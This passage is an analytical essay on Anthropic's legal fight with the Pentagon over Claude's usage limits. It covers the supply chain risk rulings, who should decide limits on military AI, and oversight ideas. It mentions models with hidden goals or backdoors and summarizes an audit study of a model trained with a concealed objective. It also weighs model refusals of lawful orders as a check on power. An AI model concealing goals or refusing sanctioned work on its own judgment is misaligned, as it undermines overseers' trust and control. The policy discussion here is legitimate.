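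Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The Pentagon did not object to them at first. It gave the company a top secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to US\$200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His argument on weapons was mostly that Claude was not yet reliable enough to do the job safely. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department and uses its new title of Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services permit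 any lawful use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that he had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

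Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though departments such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and went further, saying that no company that did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, this would have stopped a company that made boots for the military from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

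The company received formal notices under two laws on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws require challenges to be filed in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

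Her evidence was mostly the government's own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memorandum also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic had the access to do this. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

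Meanwhile, officials had kept working with the company they called a threat. They were discussing how to use its newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, which seems right.

Lin also found that the designation didn't fit the law behind it, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. It also doesn't let the secretary bar contractors from all dealings with a company, which the government conceded, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's five claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

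Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for speaking, but it did not make the company's limits binding or give it a say in how the military uses AI. The technology news site MeriTalk pointed out that the Pentagon could still drop Claude and buy from someone else, provided it did so lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and concerned a different provision, section 4713, from a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On 8 April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May,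 Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to WPXI's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute*.

Henderson was outvoted on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the main legal difference, which is that section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" what the government buys. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a supplier can be a supply chain risk even if it has good intentions.

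| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion by | Lin | Katsas, with Rao; Henderson dissenting |
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Their absence did harm | Their absence was harmless |
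| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Katsas had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Anthropic says it trains restrictions into Claude, so he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future model would refuse work that the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

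The different wording of the two laws explains most of the split between the courts, but not their disagreement about Hegseth's motive. The judges worked from largely the same record, and it would be strange if he had sent two notices on the same day for entirely different reasons. Each court may be right about part of what happened. Perhaps Hegseth would have excluded Anthropic from defence work for refusing the term, but also tried to cut it off from every company that supplies the military because of its public criticism.

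In practice the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Other agencies can use it, and so can contractors in the rest of their business. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government opposed the request because it saw no broadly significant legal question in the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet said whether it would rehear the case.

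According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling might let the government use FASCSA against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, training a model to refuse as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs could give the Pentagon a reason to exclude that company.

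### Whose veto it should be

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can remove a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. If a supplier could decide which lawful operations go ahead, a few executives would hold power over the armed forces that nobody had given them, which is a version of Wiener's first danger. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses after the sale.

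Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A general with missiles on the way should not have to wait for a company to pick up the phone. Lin found that this was an offer to relax the limits in unusual cases and that Anthropic had never asked for a wider role in military decisions. Still, a limit that the seller can waive is awkward because it makes the seller a participant in the decision, whereas generals could at least plan around a fixed limit.

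Most of the argument against a vendor's veto fails in this case, though, because Anthropic didn't have one. It could neither watch nor interrupt the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Saying in advance what it won't sell doesn't give a company command of the military. Wiener similarly withheld his paper on prediction, and like Amodei, he couldn't stop the work from going ahead elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's "safety layer" was mostly "safety theater", but as a competitor he was not a neutral judge of the contract.

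The government's actions beyond changing suppliers are worrying because they may deter other companies from asking for limits on surveillance. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The law may not help those companies much either. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that a company's refusal to allow a use is not itself speech, though its condemnation of that use is. If so, the First Amendment protects a supplier's complaints better than its refusal, even though only the refusal works as a check.

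The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed briefs supporting Anthropic, argues that people's privacy should not depend on a deal between a company and the Pentagon, and that Congress should set the limits. This is the best answer to both sides. Elected representatives would write a statute against compiling files on Americans from purchased data, and it would bind OpenAI's customers as well as Anthropic's. It would also make a contract allowing "all lawful uses" much safer to sign.

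But Congress has had years to act on purchased data and hasn't. A ruler whose party controls the legislature can also keep it from acting. Until there is a statute, a supplier's limit may be the only one in place. Even if it lasts only until the customer finds another supplier, it is better than none. One such limit forced the Pentagon to argue publicly about the surveillance of Americans, which it would probably have preferred to avoid.

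### Audits, several suppliers and outside access

Michael's memorandum warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a model that the Pentagon could not see inside. He offered no evidence that Claude had any, but the fear is reasonable in general and similar to the concern that models may have secret loyalties. The sensible response is to have independent experts examine every supplier's models, whether or not the supplier is in a dispute with the government.

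Some evidence suggests that audits can uncover a model's hidden goal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed because it could only converse with the model, as an ordinary customer does. An auditor therefore needs the kind of access that companies guard most closely. The test was easier than a real audit would be, because the teams knew there was something to find and nobody had trained the model with those particular auditors in mind.

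Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. If four companies each provide a quarter of an army's systems, a secret loyalty in one company's models controls at most a quarter of the army. But the same policy makes refusals less effective, because a ruler with an illegal order needs only one supplier whose model will carry it out. Suppose each of the four models has a 70% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is

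$$0.7^4 \approx 24\%$$

so he finds a willing one about three times out of four. Hegseth made the same point less formally when he told Amodei how many other vendors he had.

It would help to require two models from different companies to approve any serious action, since either could block it. The chance of at least one refusal would then be $1 - 0.3^2$, or 91%, though it would be lower if the companies had trained their models on similar data and the models made the same mistakes. Two models would also block more legitimate orders than one, and armies dislike equipment that delays carrying out orders.

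A human approver could replace one of the models, and many laws and company policies call for this. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for procedures that look like accountability but lack real enforcement. The reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets would be an example. If an approver has a quota to meet and no time to read the file, her signature mainly lets everyone else blame her.

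Forethought also wants courts and legislatures to have powerful AI of their own, so that the executive is not the only branch that can use it. A congressional committee could then have a model read a department's million-page contract archive in an afternoon. This would help only if the committee could get the archive. The Australian ombudsman cleared Robodebt because two departments had deceived him, and a model working from what they gave him could have made the same mistake.

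Access to records is therefore more urgent than access to models. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits and then ignored them, the company would have had no direct way of knowing, because it couldn't see the prompts. A system could automatically copy a log of its use to an inspector or court independent of the defence secretary. Judges and members of the intelligence committees already handle secrets of this kind. A supplier can act on a breach only by withdrawing the product, whereas a judge can order a programme to stop and Congress can refuse to fund it.
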